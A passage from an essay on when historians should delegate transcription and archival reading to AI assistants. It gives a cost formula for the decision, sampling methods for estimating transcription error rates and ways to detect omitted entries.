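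Dahl and colleagues also had AI coding agents write an ordinary program to sort the recognised text into entries. For 1921, the program recovered 97.5% of the entries in the typists' version, compared with 94.1% for the Gemini model. Together they recovered 98.3%. Anyone can also rerun the program, whereas Google withdrew that version of Gemini in June 2026. A historian with a long, regular register may do better to ask an assistant for a program than for a transcription.

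The researchers call these rates agreement rather than accuracy because typists make mistakes too. If the typists and the machine each got 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other, they would agree on about 98% (0.99 × 0.99). In the 1921 edition, 1,569 of the typists' entries had no counterpart in the combined version, and 2,327 of the combined version's entries had none in the typists'. Someone would have to check the page images to find out which version was right.

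Many reports of time saved leave out the time spent checking. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports that software transcribed 12 hours and 42 minutes of recordings in five hours, less than 1% of the estimated time by hand. That estimate must have been over 500 hours, or about 40 hours for each hour of recording. This comparison excludes the time to verify the transcripts, and verification may well be slow because the recordings mix languages.

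*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports a 94.4% time saving for sorting 150 interview transcripts by theme. Experts needed 450 minutes, and users of the software would need 25 minutes to request the analyses. The calculation excludes verification because human work needs it too. But excluding the same amount of time from both totals makes the percentage saving larger. If verification took two minutes per transcript either way, the totals would be 750 and 325 minutes, and the saving would be 57%. It would be smaller still if the software's output needed closer checking than an expert's.

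Sometimes a person needs to have read the documents to check an AI's answers about them. King's College London's *From archives to algorithms* describes an experiment by Vincent Hiribarren, a historian at the college, with documents on the war in Cameroon. He took three to four days to read them, and AI took less than five minutes. Because he had read the documents himself, he could judge the AI's answers well. He found some of them vague and warned of speculation and confirmation bias.

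### What historians learn while searching

An assistant can also keep researchers from learning things by accident. Lara Putnam, a historian at the University of Pittsburgh, made this argument about keyword search in *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016). Before newspapers were searchable, a historian tracing a migrant had to work out which town's paper to try and for which years, which meant learning something about the town. Then she had to page through the shipping news and local quarrels to find the migrant's name. With full-text search, she can find the name in a place she knows nothing about.

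Putnam wanted to keep search, which lets historians follow people across borders in ways that were hardly practical before. But she worried that historians could now make discoveries faster than they could learn the context to interpret them, and that they would neglect places whose papers nobody had digitised. Henriot saw this neglect in his students, who concluded that a journal that wasn't online might as well not exist. AI assistants extend both problems, because they can summarise articles as well as find them.

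Slow reading also affects which questions historians ask. Humphries found the sketchbook by browsing a catalogue while he was working on the authorship of another book. He noticed that it showed Fort St Joseph, of which few pictures survive, because he had visited the site with his family. By sending the image to Parks Canada, he unintentionally started the investigation by Zettek and Patterson. GPT-6.2 Astra very quickly answered the question of who had made the sketchbook, but the question arose because Humphries had noticed it in the catalogue.

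A committee report from the Simpson Center (2026), a humanities centre at the University of Washington, calls historical research "inefficient, and purposefully so". The committee argues that expertise comes only from long engagement with the evidence. It goes too far in calling the idea that a language model could do historical work a category error, since identifying Chabot surely was historical work. But Humphries's expertise made the sketchbook interesting to him and prepared him to judge the match with the diary.

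Inefficiency also does harm, because historians avoid sources that would take too long to read. *Reading for Structure* describes a 159-page guest register from the Hermitage Plantation near Savannah, Georgia, which thousands of tourists signed between 1933 and 1935. Transcribing it by hand could have taken months, and many such registers never get transcribed. At first, an AI model invented names and merged entries. With detailed instructions, including one not to guess, it produced a draft that an editor could correct. The historians could then map where the visitors came from. Without the model, the register might never have been transcribed.

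### A test for delegating

A rough calculation can help a researcher decide. Delegating a task pays when

*C* + *pL* < *R*

where *C* is the time needed to instruct the assistant and check its work, *p* is the chance that a serious error survives the checking, *L* is the time such an error would cost, and *R* is the time needed to read the material oneself.

Suppose a historian would need 40 hours to read a set of letters. Checking the assistant's version takes 6 hours, with a 5% chance of missing an error that would force the historian to redo a chapter, which would take 100 hours. The expected time for delegating is 6 + 0.05 × 100 = 11 hours, so it saves 29 hours on average. Delegating would save time on average as long as the chance of missing such an error stayed below 34%.

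The answer depends heavily on *L*. If the error would waste 700 hours, perhaps because a whole book relies on one letter, delegating comes to 6 + 35 = 41 hours and no longer saves time. The same transcription can therefore be good enough for one project and too risky for another. Some losses, such as a damaged reputation or a family told the wrong date of death, are hard to express in hours.

People also make mistakes when they read. If the historian working alone had a 3% chance of the same 100-hour error, the fair comparison would be between 11 hours and 43. Human error matters most in long, dull registers, where tired readers skip lines too.

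A learner has to add *V*, the value of the practice that delegating would take away:

*C* + *pL* + *V* < *R*

One way to estimate *V* is to ask how many hours of other training would teach the same thing. If transcribing the 40 hours of letters would replace 30 hours of a course in old handwriting, delegating takes 11 + 30 = 41 hours once the course is counted, so the student should do the transcription. For someone who has read that handwriting for ten years, *V* is close to zero. *V* also falls as the task goes on. The experiments on skill are too short and too unlike archival work to give a figure for *V*, so the student and teacher have to judge it themselves.

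### How many rows to check

The researcher also needs some idea of *p*, which depends on how many errors there are. For a ledger like Shipboy & Henry's, she can draw 300 rows at random and compare each with its image. At 30 seconds a row, this takes two and a half hours, compared with 67 hours for all 8,002 rows.

Suppose she finds no errors. If a share *e* of all the rows is wrong, the chance that *n* random rows are all correct is

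(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 1% of rows are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean sample would therefore be quite unlikely if the error rate were above 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that, so some 80 of the 8,002 rows could still be wrong. Statisticians use 3/*n* as a shortcut for the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample of *n* rows, with about 95% confidence.

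Showing that the error rate is much below 1% takes far more checking. To be equally confident that no more than eight rows were wrong, she would need to check about 2,500 rows, nearly a third of the ledger, and find no errors. If she instead found three errors in her 300 rows, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, or about 200 rows.

The rows have to be chosen at random, because the first 300 may all be in one clerk's neat handwriting while the errors are in his successor's scrawl. She also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, since modernised spellings would ruin a study of spelling but wouldn't affect a study of prices.

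Whether 80 wrong rows matter depends on how she uses the data. They would hardly change the average price of sugar over several years, unless the errors all went in the same direction. But if she writes that a particular man bought gunpowder in a particular week, her claim depends on one row, and she should check that row against the page however good the sample was.

### Finding what is missing

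Checking a sample of rows can't reveal an omission, because a missing row is never in the sample. All 8,002 rows could match their images even if another 200 entries on the page were never transcribed. Comparing several models doesn't solve this either. All three of Humphries's models made the same five deletions, and Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe entries that both the typists and the machine missed. One reader commented under Humphries's post that Gemini could skip whole lines.

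The search for omissions therefore has to start from the images. A simple method is to count the entries on each image and compare that with the number of rows in the transcription. At a minute each, 353 images would take about six hours. It would also help to check some pages line by line, because an invented row could cancel out a missing one in the count. The count should include marginal notes, which don't fit the columns and which the model used on the Havana registers sometimes left out.

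Checking only a few pages is a weak test for omissions. Fifteen images contain about 340 entries, more than the 300 in the sample of rows, but omissions are likely to cluster on awkward pages, so the number of pages matters, not the number of entries. If all fifteen are complete, 18% of the images, or about 64, could still have something missing.

If the clerk wrote a total at the foot of each ledger page, a skipped purchase can also be detected because the remaining entries add up to less than that total. A prison register or a guest book has no such totals, so the count is more important.

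### A student, a specialist and a grandson

The table applies the test to three imaginary users. All the numbers are in hours and are only illustrations.

| User and task | Checking (*C*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Practice lost (*V*) | Reading it oneself (*R*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student with a 30-page register | 4 | 10% of 20 = 2 | 15 | 15 | 21 is more than 15, so read it |
| A specialist with an 8,002-row ledger | 15 | 5% of 200 = 10 | 0 | 133 | 25 is less than 133, so delegate |
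| A grandson with one question | 0.5 | 10% of 10 = 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.5 is less than 20, so delegate |

If practice had no value, the student would delegate, since 6 hours is far less than 15. But a student who can't yet read the handwriting will miss more of the errors, so the 10% is probably optimistic. If she does delegate, the sampling check is good training, because it makes her compare a transcription with the page.

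The specialist gains the most. She spends 15 hours checking: two and a half on the random rows, six on counting the entries on the images, and the rest on looking up every row she plans to cite. She should also read some pages just to learn what the ledger is like, for the reasons Putnam gives. She saves more than 100 hours, so she has time to do that for a few days.

The grandson wants to know when his grandfather came home from a prison camp. He doesn't read German, so without the assistant he would have to pay someone to read the files or give up. If the assistant finds a card with the name and date, he can compare the card's image with the transcription in a few minutes. The main danger is that the card belongs to another man with the same name, so the assistant should also show the birth date and home town.

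Sampling can't help him because he has only one record, and even if the collection has a low error rate, this card may be one of the exceptions. The archive should sample the records and publish the result. He also can't easily discover omissions. The card may be in a box that nobody has scanned, so when the assistant finds nothing, it should report how much it searched, as Finn and Khosrowi recommend, and explain how to ask an archivist.

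### How this compares with professional guidance

The American Historical Association's guiding principles on AI cover teaching and learning, so they apply to the student. The association recognises that AI can improve teaching, and it wants students to use their historical training to assess AI output. The calculation mostly supports the association's rules on summaries and footnotes. A wrong summary does little harm when the student is about to read the article anyway, but an invented source could lose her the grade, and checking the original takes minutes.

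Unlike the calculation, the association's principles are meant to help students learn historical thinking, which is a reason to give *V* a high value even if the assistant makes no mistakes. Someone who only counted hours would tell a student to delegate as soon as the assistant was accurate enough. *The Graduate Program*, from Columbia's History Department, is stricter for people training to be historians. It says the work relies on scholars "directly encountering and interpreting primary sources", though it also encourages graduate students to think about how they use language models.

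For the specialist, Jaskulski recommends delegating partial tasks such as transcription and preliminary classification, while people judge reliability and draw the conclusions. That division fits the ledger but fits the sketchbook less well, because there the model also formed the hypothesis and Humphries confirmed it. It may be better to delegate work when a person can check the result against a document. Humphries could check the hypothesis against Chabot's diary, but he couldn't have checked an unsupported opinion about the artist's motives that way.

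The association's committee on research and publications could usefully ask authors who rely on machine transcriptions to report how many rows they compared with the images, how they chose those rows, how many errors they found, and whether they looked for missing entries.
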